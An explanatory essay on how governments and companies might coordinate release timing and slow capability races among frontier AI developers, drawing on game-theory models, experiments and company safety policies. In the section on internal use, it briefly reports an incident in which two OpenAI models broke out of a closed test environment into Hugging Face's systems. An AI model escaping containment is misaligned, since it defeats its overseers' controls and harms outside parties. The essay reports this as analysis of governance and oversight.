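# State and Private Coordination of Release Timing and Capability Races among Frontier AI Developers

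## What would be coordinated, and by whom

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A handful, most of them American, compete to build the best model and to get it to customers first. Some of their leaders say they would rather go more slowly. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told reporters in late July 2026 that the company had talked with White House officials about "the need to pace it as the models get more capable", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. By September, such remarks had grown into a public call to slow down.

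A capability race is competition in which each developer moves faster than it would choose to if its rivals moved slower. Coordination here means any arrangement under which several developers hold back together, whether they agree on it among themselves, promise it to a government, or obey a law. They may hold back the sale of a model they have already built or the building of the next one.

### The developers in late 2026

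The three leading developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are American companies. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models independently, combines nine evaluations of office work, coding, science and general knowledge into a single score. Its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score in mid-November and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra the second highest, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon (60 points) and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 (59) close behind.

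The ranking of the top models depends on the test. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on their own benchmark of 206 tasks, ranging from chip design to law, though they thought it bad at software engineering. The ranking also changes within weeks. On 27 October, Google's best model scored 50 on the Artificial Analysis index, eight points behind the leader. Three weeks later, Google had a model that scored 60.

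Meta and SpaceX come next. Elon Musk folded xAI, which makes the Grok models, into SpaceX, so the same developer appears under either name. Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) reported in August that Grok 4.6 scored about the same as a leading OpenAI model of the time. A Meta employee told Axios that the company still felt behind the leaders. Nvidia's main business is hardware, including the chips many of the other developers train on, but it often takes part when governments call the developers in.

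The main developers outside the United States are the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Europe has Mistral, a French company. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, grades nine companies as the world's leading developers, four of them Chinese or French.

Several of these companies publish open-weight models, meaning models whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Not all such models are Chinese; Meta released one in August that is small enough for a laptop. How far open-weight models trail closed ones depends on the measure. In October, Artificial Analysis gave the best open-weight models then available for download, from DeepSeek and Z.ai, 32 points, compared with 58 for the leading model. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 and beat every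 other model on one of the nine component tests, which sets tasks in a command-line terminal. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that open-weight models lag by six to seven months in hacking and other cyber skills. The commercial gap is much larger. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn from AI.

### From training to general release

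A model passes through roughly four stages, and a developer can stop at any of them.

The developer first trains the model by running huge amounts of text, code and other data through a network of numbers, called parameters or weights. A program adjusts these numbers to improve the network's outputs. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and carry out long tasks. The result is a file of numbers, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

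Internal use comes next. Staff use the model on the company's own code and research, while outsiders may not know that it exists. This stage carries its own risks, and the Future of Life Institute advises OpenAI to assess them before a model goes into broad internal use. Some models never go beyond this stage. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes a July incident in which two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI said one of the two was an "internal-only research prototype" that it had never meant to release.

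In the third stage, limited access, the developer gives a chosen group access to the model, often security firms, large customers or government testers, and watches what they find. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to "trusted partners", at the US government's request, so that officials could assess its capabilities, and then to the public on 9 July 2026 (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*).

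General release, the last stage, takes two forms. Usually the developer keeps the weights on its own computers and sells access over the internet. It can then withdraw a model after release, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls. A developer that publishes the weights can't do this, because other people already have copies. A developer can also offer access to a model before publishing its weights. Artificial Analysis scored Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, when Moonshot had not yet published the weights.

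Release timing means when, and to whom, a developer makes a finished model available. It covers only the last two of the four stages.

### Slowing release and slowing development

A developer can use an unreleased model internally to build the next one, so delaying a release does not necessarily slow development. A developer can also stop a training run and keep selling the models it has finished.

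OpenAI has delayed both a release and development. It held GPT-5.6 back from the general public while partners previewed it, and Altman said the company had to pause its own model training after the Hugging Face breach. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast capabilities advance without pausing development. For example, a developer might cap the computing power that goes into each new model.

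Two bills that members of Congress put forward in late 2026 would regulate different stages of AI development. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would apply earlier. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, set limits on "the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. Neither bill is law. If a rule like the MONITOR Act's covers only release, a company could still use its strongest model in-house.

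How much that freedom matters depends on recursive self-improvement, the repeated use of AI systems to build more capable AI systems. Each generation of models would do more of the work of designing and training its successor, and might do it faster than people could. In June 2026, Anthropic said its Claude models were writing more than 80% of its internal code, Axios reported. But code is only part of the work, and someone still has to choose which experiments to run and interpret the results, so the figure alone doesn't show how close AI systems are to building their successors without people.

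### Four arrangements

Restraint can depend on a company's promise alone, on the full power of a state, or on something in between. Four arrangements illustrate this range.

Unilateral promises are at one end of the range. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" tier of risk, and the company has pledged that if its models reach that tier, it will pause development until it can build better controls. No other company is party to this pledge, and OpenAI both set the threshold and decides whether a model has crossed it. The July breach illustrates the difficulty. Several outside experts thought it might have met the definition, Nolan writes, and the company had not confirmed whether it did.

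Companies can also make an agreement with each other. For example, three developers might sign a contract under which none of them will train a model with more than a stated amount of computing power before a stated date. Each accepts the limit because the other two do, unlike a company that makes a promise alone. The term "private coordination" covers both lone promises and agreements among companies, because neither has government power behind it.

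A contract of this sort raises problems under antitrust law (called competition law in Europe), which prohibits agreements between competitors that restrain competition. The law is usually applied to firms that fix prices or divide up markets. But competitors who agree to hold back a product also restrain competition, whatever their reasons, and might be taken to court. A government can remove some of that risk by granting an antitrust exemption, or waiver, which lets competitors make agreements the law might otherwise punish. The companies would still make the agreement themselves.

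In a state-brokered pledge, companies make a voluntary commitment to a government and face no legal penalty for breaking it. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed one, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", with the White House in September 2026. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* says it has four points and centres on independent audits and internal controls. In early December the companies and the chairs of the administration's AI task force added deadlines. Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December and that they set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. The deadlines make a lapse easier to spot, but the accord remains "nonbinding", according to the news site Semafor,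 quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

The most compulsory form of coordination is a rule imposed by law. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 within days of its public release, under an export-control directive that cited national security. The order applied only to Anthropic, which could not lawfully decline. Licensing is broader because it forbids everyone from carrying out an activity, such as release or training, until an authority permits it. Schiff's bill would require a licence for release.

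Some cases, such as the delay of GPT-5.6, don't fit neatly at one point on the scale. Hiscott and colleagues say the government requested the delay, while Nolan writes that OpenAI "was forced" to delay the full rollout and to split access into tiers. Both may be right, since a request from an agency that has just suspended a rival's product is hard to refuse. The term "release control" covers such cases because it means government influence, formal or informal, over when a model is released and who may use it. Pre-release review is narrower. It means that the government tests a model before the developer makes it available, and the government may or may not have the power to block the release.

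### Five questions for every case

Arrangements with the same label can work very differently. Five questions show how they differ, and the questions apply equally well to AI and to an older industry.

1. Whom does the arrangement bind? The September accord has six signatories, while the Commerce Department's order fell on one developer. It also matters which activity the arrangement covers, since a company that has promised to delay a release has promised nothing about its next training run.

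2. Who can check? At the weakest, outsiders have only the company's own reports. An auditor whom the company hires sees more, though it depends on its client for the fee. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with ongoing, employee-like access inside a developer, and the SAFE draft would put government evaluators in that position, according to Hashim and colleagues. The MONITOR Act would rely on independent verification organisations instead. Release is the easier thing to check, because customers notice a new model on the day it appears. A training run happens inside a data centre, where it may look from outside like any other heavy computing job.

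3. What does defection cost? To defect is to break the arrangement while others keep to it. The price might be a week of bad press, a lawsuit, a fine, or the loss of permission to sell. What counts is how that price compares with the reward, which could be several months' lead over everyone who kept their word.

4. Who stays outside? None of the Chinese developers signed the September accord, and neither did Mistral. The lag that Epoch AI measured gives a rough idea of what this could mean. If the leading companies held back some new hacking capability for a year and everyone else carried on at the same pace, an open-weight model might offer it to anyone after six or seven months. (Very rough: outsiders may learn a good deal from the models that the leaders release, in which case they would slow down somewhat too.)

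5. Who gains? A freeze suits whoever is ahead when it starts. A delay that falls only on the leader suits the company in second place. Rules can also tilt towards the firms that helped to write them, and regulatory capture is the name for this, the shaping of rules to serve the firms they are meant to restrain. A licence might require tests so expensive that only the three or four richest developers could pay for them, for instance, and those developers might then lobby to keep it. Capture is hard to establish from the outcome alone, because a safety rule that does exactly what its drafters intended can still make somebody richer.

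## Why a developer that slows down alone expects to lose

In a hypothetical example, two developers, A and B, each choose whether to race or slow down. The table shows what each would get, in made-up units that combine profit, market position and safety.

| | B slows down | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A races** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

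If developer B slows down, developer A gets a payoff of 5 by racing and 3 by slowing down too. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by slowing down. A does better by racing either way, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both slowing down. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios used the term for the AI race in July 2026.

Remarks by two chief executives fit part of the table. Asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 if he would support a pause that all his rivals were sure to join, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said "I think so", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes the exchange, along with Amodei's caveat that an enforceable agreement is very hard to get. Both men seem to prefer the 3 from pausing together to the 1 from racing together, but their answers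 don't show whether either would give up the 5 from racing while the others pause.

### Repeating the game

Real developers face this choice repeatedly, so they can punish each other. Suppose A and B agree to slow down, and each will race forever once it catches the other racing. Let d, between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer puts on the next period compared with this one. If both keep the agreement, each gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − d) in total.

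Now suppose B cheats and A takes k periods to notice. B gets 5 in each of those k periods and 1 in every period afterwards. Its total is (5 − 4d^k)/(1 − d). Keeping the agreement is at least as good when 3 ≥ 5 − 4d^k, or

d^k ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

| Periods before A notices (k) | Lowest d at which restraint holds |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.84 |

The quantity d^k is the weight that B puts today on the start of its punishment. If B only discounted the future at a normal interest rate, say 3% a year, that weight would take about 23 years to fall to a half, and almost any agreement would hold. But d also has to include the chance that the race is still undecided next period. A developer that believes there is a one-in-five chance each quarter that somebody wins the race outright has a d of at most 0.8. At d = 0.8, the agreement holds if a breach is detected within three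 quarters (0.8³ = 0.51) and fails if detection takes four (0.8⁴ = 0.41).

Three months is a reasonable length for a period. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which tracks leading developers across two dozen benchmarks, puts the median time between a developer's advances at roughly two and a half to five months.

The prospect of a permanent win threatens the agreement more than slow detection does. Suppose k periods of secret racing are enough for B to win for good and keep getting 5 in every later period. B then compares 5 forever with 3 forever, and no value of d can save the agreement. This is why recursive self-improvement worries people who would otherwise trust repeated dealing to keep rivals honest. If a few months' lead could become permanent, the threat of later punishment would not deter secret racing.

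Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model the detection problem more fully. Two firms choose how fast to advance while safety knowledge grows at a fixed speed, and both risk disaster whenever the leading firm's capabilities outpace that knowledge. Each firm sees its rival's new capabilities only after a lag, when the rival deploys them. If the risk is low, the firms race however short the lag is. If it is high enough, restraint can hold at any lag. At intermediate risk, restraint can hold only up to a certain lag, because a longer one lets a firm that cheats build a lead its rival can't later undo. Embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting on internal models before release. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* mentions METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as an example.

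Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) adds that computing power keeps growing during a pause, so the same secret breach leaves less time to respond in the second year of an agreement than in the first. Monitoring has to improve to keep that response time from shrinking.

### Adding a penalty

A government could change the payoffs by fining developers that race. If it catches a racing developer with probability q and fines it F, the expected fine is qF. Racing against a rival that slows down then yields 5 − qF, which is less than the 3 from slowing down if qF is more than 2. Racing against a rival that also races yields 1 − qF, which is less than the 0 from slowing down if qF is more than 1. So if qF is more than 2, each developer does best by slowing down, whatever the other does. If the government catches one racing developer in four, the fine has to be more than 8, well above the most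 a developer could earn by racing for a period.

If the law doesn't reach B, for instance because B is in another country, B still faces the original payoffs, so it races. A still faces the fine, so it slows down and gets 0, its worst outcome in the table, while B gets 5. A then has a strong reason to ask its government to repeal the law.

### Cutting safety to win

The game above has only two speeds. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) asked how much safety a team would give up to finish first.

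In this model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and picks a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can catch up by cutting safety. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team values a rival's success as much as its own, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

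In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety, s, by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. But it would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no team can do better by changing its choice alone. The chance of disaster is then 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en.

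Armstrong and colleagues solved two other cases, one where each team knows its own capability and one where everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams usually increases the danger. The exception is when teams know only their own capability and capability matters a lot, because extra teams then make it more likely that a strong team wins, and strong teams don't need to cut corners on safety. More information also usually increases the danger. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level depends on the size of its lead. At e = 1, a leader who is only 0.1 ahead picks a safety level of 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster.

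The result on information differs from that of *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, where seeing more of a rival makes restraint easier, because the two papers make different assumptions. In *Racing to the Precipice* each team chooses once, the first to finish takes everything, and no team can punish another, so a team can use information only to judge how close the race is. In a repeated game, it can also use information to check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. If an evaluator confirmed that a developer was within an agreed limit without publishing how capable its models were, rivals would learn more about whether the developer was keeping the agreement and less about how close the race was.

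### Changing the payoffs

In a 2019 paper on cooperation between AI companies, Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield treated the payoffs as something companies could change. They named five things that make cooperation more likely. One is trust that the other side will cooperate. The other four correspond to cells in the table above: a bigger gain when everyone cooperates (raise the 3), a smaller loss for whoever cooperates alone (raise the 0), a smaller gain from not cooperating when the other side does (lower the 5), and a bigger loss when nobody cooperates (lower the 1). They offered no formal model, so their paper can't be used to work out how large any of these changes would need to be.

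*To regulate or not* (Han et al., 2019) models a race in which teams must complete a fixed number of steps. At each step, a team either pays for precautions and moves at normal speed, or skips them and moves faster. A team that skips precautions more often is more likely to suffer a setback, which hurts only that team.

In later work on voluntary commitments, Han and co-authors compared punishing all risk-taking with letting teams choose whether to sign a binding pledge, with sanctions for those who sign and then cheat. They preferred the pledge because a regulator who punishes all risk-taking also punishes fast work that carries little risk and that society would want. The September 2026 accord between the White House and six companies has no such sanctions, so their result does not support the accord as it stands.

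### What one developer's restraint buys

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to quantify what happens when one developer slows down and its rivals don't have to. The paper models three developers during a "takeoff", the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts in every field. When they race, each puts half its computing power into capability research, and the takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the developers' joint payoff would lengthen the takeoff to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%.

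If only one developer follows that rule, its two rivals slow down a little, cutting research from 50% of their computing power to 35%. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction only 27% as large as when all three follow the rule, even though the developer that held back has almost stopped doing research.

The reason lies in how much safety each party demands in exchange for waiting. Under the common rule, another month's delay is worth it if it lowers the cumulative hazard (the monthly rate of catastrophe, added up over the takeoff) by 0.25 percentage points. A racing developer wants 8.3 points. Gan's formula for this hurdle is

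Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of developers, r the monthly discount rate, π the prize's share of the industry's value, and κ how strongly an early arrival improves the odds of winning it. The values are 3, 0.25%, 0.5 and 0.075. The first term, 0.75, reflects impatience and the fact that each developer counts only a third of the danger it adds. The other 7.5 comes from the contest for the prize.

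The hurdle rises with the number of developers. In the model, two developers would put 11% of their computing power into research, while four would put in 95%, the most the model allows. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts resources from safety to speed. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Above a certain market size, the firms in that paper race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

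These numbers are illustrative. Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set κ so that the developers would race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% instead, the racing hurdle drops to 1.7 points, still about seven times the hurdle under the common rule. Other models simplify in other ways. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists its use of only two identical players among its limitations. I put much more weight on the direction of such results than on their size.

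### If racing could ruin everyone

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Gan's model and both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, a disaster hurts the developer that caused it as well as everyone else. The opening table leaves this out. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that including this harm can change the kind of game being played. Let W be the value of winning, D the harm from doom, and p the chance that whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. If nobody builds it, nobody gains or loses. A player who builds it while the other waits has an expected payoff of (1 − p)W − pD, which is worse than waiting when p is greater than W/(W + D). That threshold is 50% if doom is as bad as winning is good, and 10% if doom is nine times as bad.

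The same thing happens in the opening table if expected harm lowers both developers' payoffs by 3 whenever either one races. Racing alone now yields 2, slowing down together still yields 3, racing together yields −2, and slowing down alone yields −3. A developer that trusts its rival to slow down will slow down too. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Cooperation in a stag hunt depends more on assurance that others will cooperate than on punishment for those who don't.

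Slowing down alone is the worst outcome for a developer, even when both firms would be better off slowing down together. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* gives a worked example. Against a rival that always races, a leader that slows down gets a payoff of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it gets if it keeps racing.

In *Racing to Ruin*, the outcome depends heavily on trust, because each firm suspects that its rival might be the type that never stops. If trust is low, both race until disaster, while at moderate levels of trust they may either stop at once or never stop. Faster detection can do harm at moderate levels of trust, because a firm that will quickly learn of its rival's stop has less to lose by waiting to stop second.

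The essay's argument also depends on what the players believe. A chief executive who thinks p is 1%, or thinks winning is worth almost any risk, is still in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Experiments with people and language models

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Unsafe choices also raised the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

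The experimenters had registered two predictions in advance, and both failed. People did not choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. In analyses the experimenters added afterwards, players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, with odds about 1.8 times as high in the fullest statistical model. Players who were behind also tended to choose Unsafe more often, but this effect was statistically significant in one version of the full model but not in another.

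The experiment somewhat supports the idea that people race because their rivals do. It is weaker evidence about companies, because the participants had little at stake compared with a chief executive. The game also left out shared catastrophe, since a setback hit only the player who took the risk.

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) gave the same game to language models and extended it to more than two players. The models followed more extreme policies than people did. This difference may matter if companies ever let AI systems advise them on strategy, but the models' choices are poor evidence of how companies run by people behave.

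### Release dates and testing times

GPT-5.2 is the clearest case outside the laboratory of one developer's release affecting a rival's timing. After Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, Sam Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI, moving staff and computing power to ChatGPT. OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-5.2 later in December but brought it forward under pressure from competitors, according to a report by The Verge copied in techyes' *Openai gpt 5 2 release date code red google response*. Some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve it, according to a TechCrunch report copied in aggregoctt's *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo*.

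Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, disputed part of this, saying that the code red had helped with the release but was "not the reason it is coming out this week in particular" (Fortune, *OpenAI GPT-5.2 launch aims to silence concerns it is falling behind Google*, 2025). Even if competition did move the date, it did so only by weeks.

Releases that fall close together are weaker evidence of a race than they look. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex at the same moment as Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex drops as Anthropic upgrades Claude* described the timing as deliberate. But developers now release so many models that some launches will coincide by chance. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counted 8 flagship releases from seven developers in 2023 (from March onwards), 24 in 2025, and 23 in the first half of 2026. If you scattered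 23 releases at random over six months, you would expect one or two pairs to land on the same day. Launches in the same minute are harder to attribute to chance, but they show only that a company chose the hour of its launch with a rival in mind.

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers just days to evaluate its new models, citing eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). GPT-4 had been tested for six months. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* adds that the sources attributed the shorter testing to a wish to keep up with Meta, Google and xAI. This is what *Racing to the Precipice* would lead one to expect. But the report covers only one company and a handful of models, its sources are anonymous, and better tools could account for some of the time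 saved. Separating competition from other causes would require testing times for many models at several companies, and a measure of how close their rivals were at the time.

### The race to the top

Amodei has long argued that competition can also push developers towards safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this the "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers.

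A reputation for safety would raise a developer's payoff from slowing down in the opening table. To make slowing down better than racing, it would have to add more than 1 if the rival races and more than 2 if the rival slows down.

Customers could produce an effect of that size if they punished carelessness. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) models teams that divide a market in proportion to their speed, except that a team caught skipping precautions earns nothing. If skipping them makes a team one and a half times as fast as a single careful rival, its share rises from 50% to 60% as long as it isn't caught. Leaving aside the cost of precautions and any final prize, skipping them lowers the team's expected earnings once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in six.

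Business customers can switch developers. Several company leaders told Axios that they avoid long commitments to any one model (*AI's endless game of thrones*, 2026). A developer that slows down could therefore lose customers quickly, but it could also win them back, which would make a rival's lead less decisive.

The evidence from hiring is thin. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, points out that people who want a job at Anthropic have a reason to cite practices Anthropic likes, which could mislead other companies about what recruits care about. He also objects that Anthropic's strategy draws rivals into a race on capability as well as safety. Amodei concedes that being ahead "also accelerates the field".

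A bigger problem with relying on the race to the top to slow development is that companies can copy a rival's testing methods without losing their place in the race, but they risk losing it if they copy a delay. Amodei himself wants governments and industry to govern the pace of development together. He also writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission, which suggests that restraint has hurt it commercially.

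A good test would follow a developer that chose to delay a strong model for safety reasons while its rivals did not. If the objection is right, the developer should keep or gain customers over the next year, compared with similar developers that didn't wait. It should also find it easier to hire people who have better-paid offers elsewhere, and its rivals should start delaying models of their own. The delay of GPT-5.6 and the suspension of Fable 5 don't test the objection, because the US government asked for the delay and ordered the suspension.

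## Promises to pause, and what became of them

A developer that expects to lose out by slowing down alone will want a way out of any promise to slow down. Most such promises that frontier developers made between 2018 and early 2026 had a way out, either because the text provided one or because the company had the right to change the text.

### OpenAI's offer to stop competing

OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, worried in its 2018 charter that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for safety precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

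The offer makes sense under the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where a leader takes more care the further ahead it is. A runner-up that drops out gives the leader time to take that care. OpenAI later cited the clause in *Planning for AGI and beyond* as one of the ways it had tried to align its own incentives with a good outcome.

OpenAI has never publicly invoked the clause, and it's hard to see how it would. The company would have to decide what counts as success and estimate a rival's chance of achieving it without seeing the rival's unreleased models. The charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify how to measure "most" or who would measure it. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to an Axios report that Tech Trenches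 quotes. At the same briefing he welcomed reporters to "the AGI era". If OpenAI believes it has already reached AGI, no rival can reach it first, and the clause can never apply.

OpenAI would also have to decide that the rival was value-aligned and safety-conscious. Anthropic, the obvious candidate, competes with OpenAI for customers, staff and investors. A deal in which one competitor withdraws to help another could raise antitrust problems.

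The charter survived OpenAI's 2025 restructuring and was still on its website in June 2026. But *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), the company's newer statement, does not include the promise to step aside. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer do so. That goes a little too far, since OpenAI hadn't withdrawn the charter. Altman also wrote that there would be periods when OpenAI needed to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". OpenAI would then be waiting together with others, rather than giving way on its own as the charter promised, and Altman did not specify what would trigger such a wait.

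### Tying a pause to a test

Anthropic relied on tests of its own models instead of guesses about a rival's. Its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, consisted largely of if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain level of capability, such as being able to help someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-3, for example, calls for classifiers that screen what users ask and what the model answers, and for better protection against theft of the model's weights. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models", according to the original wording quoted by PC Gamer.

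A pause of this kind is less of a burden than the charter's, because the company can end it by finishing the safeguards. It also gives staff a reason to start on them early. Anthropic (2026) says that the policy pushed it to develop better classifiers, and that it activated ASL-3 in May 2025 at a reasonable cost. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for a research institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, that 11 companies had followed Anthropic by early 2026.

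Outsiders could do little to check compliance. Anthropic (2026) lists lapses it found when reviewing its first year under its own policy. It finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and it extended the testing interval from three months to six. The lapses were small, but Anthropic itself wrote the policy, found the breaches, assessed the risk and relaxed the requirements.

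The frameworks also contained exceptions. Anthropic's first version allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, in October 2024, had a much broader exception, under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge how high the overall risk was and press the US government to regulate.

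OpenAI added a similar escape clause in April 2025. It wrote that if another frontier developer "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". It said it would first confirm that the risks had really changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune reported that critics of the new framework objected to the clause.

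The conditions limit the clause more than the one sentence suggests, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. The clause also lets the least careful developer influence everyone else's standard, because a company that drops its safeguards gives OpenAI grounds to weaken its own, even if OpenAI doesn't go as far.

There was some restraint inside companies. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign about OpenAI's restructuring, reports that Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit board, testified in the lawsuit between Elon Musk and Altman that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". The committee has the power to halt a release. The two requests are better evidence of a working safeguard than any policy document, but they concern releases and are weak evidence of whether OpenAI would stop training.

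### Anthropic withdraws its commitment

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version that no longer committed it to pause if its safeguards fell behind.

Anthropic's main reason was the collective action problem. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

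Gan's model supports only part of Anthropic's argument, because in the model one developer's restraint still lowers the risk somewhat. The stronger claim, that pausing alone could make the world less safe, holds only if the companies that overtake Anthropic are less careful than it is. That may be true, but Anthropic is not a neutral judge of how careful its competitors are.

The tests had also turned out to be less decisive than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were still ambiguous. By the time such studies finish, more powerful models are available. A company will struggle to persuade others to stop at a threshold if it isn't sure whether its own models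 have crossed it.

Some of the later safeguards may also have been unachievable. The old policy implied that the most capable models would need protection against theft by states. RAND, a research organisation, had concluded that meeting its highest security standard was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security community. Williams and Freund add that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force a pause.

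The rewrite came in the same month as a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which wanted unrestricted military use of Anthropic's models. The dispute is unlikely to have been the main cause, because Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it for about a year.

The new policy keeps two commitments to delay, both of which depend on competitors. The commitments cover only "highly capable" models, meaning those that could automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons or AI.

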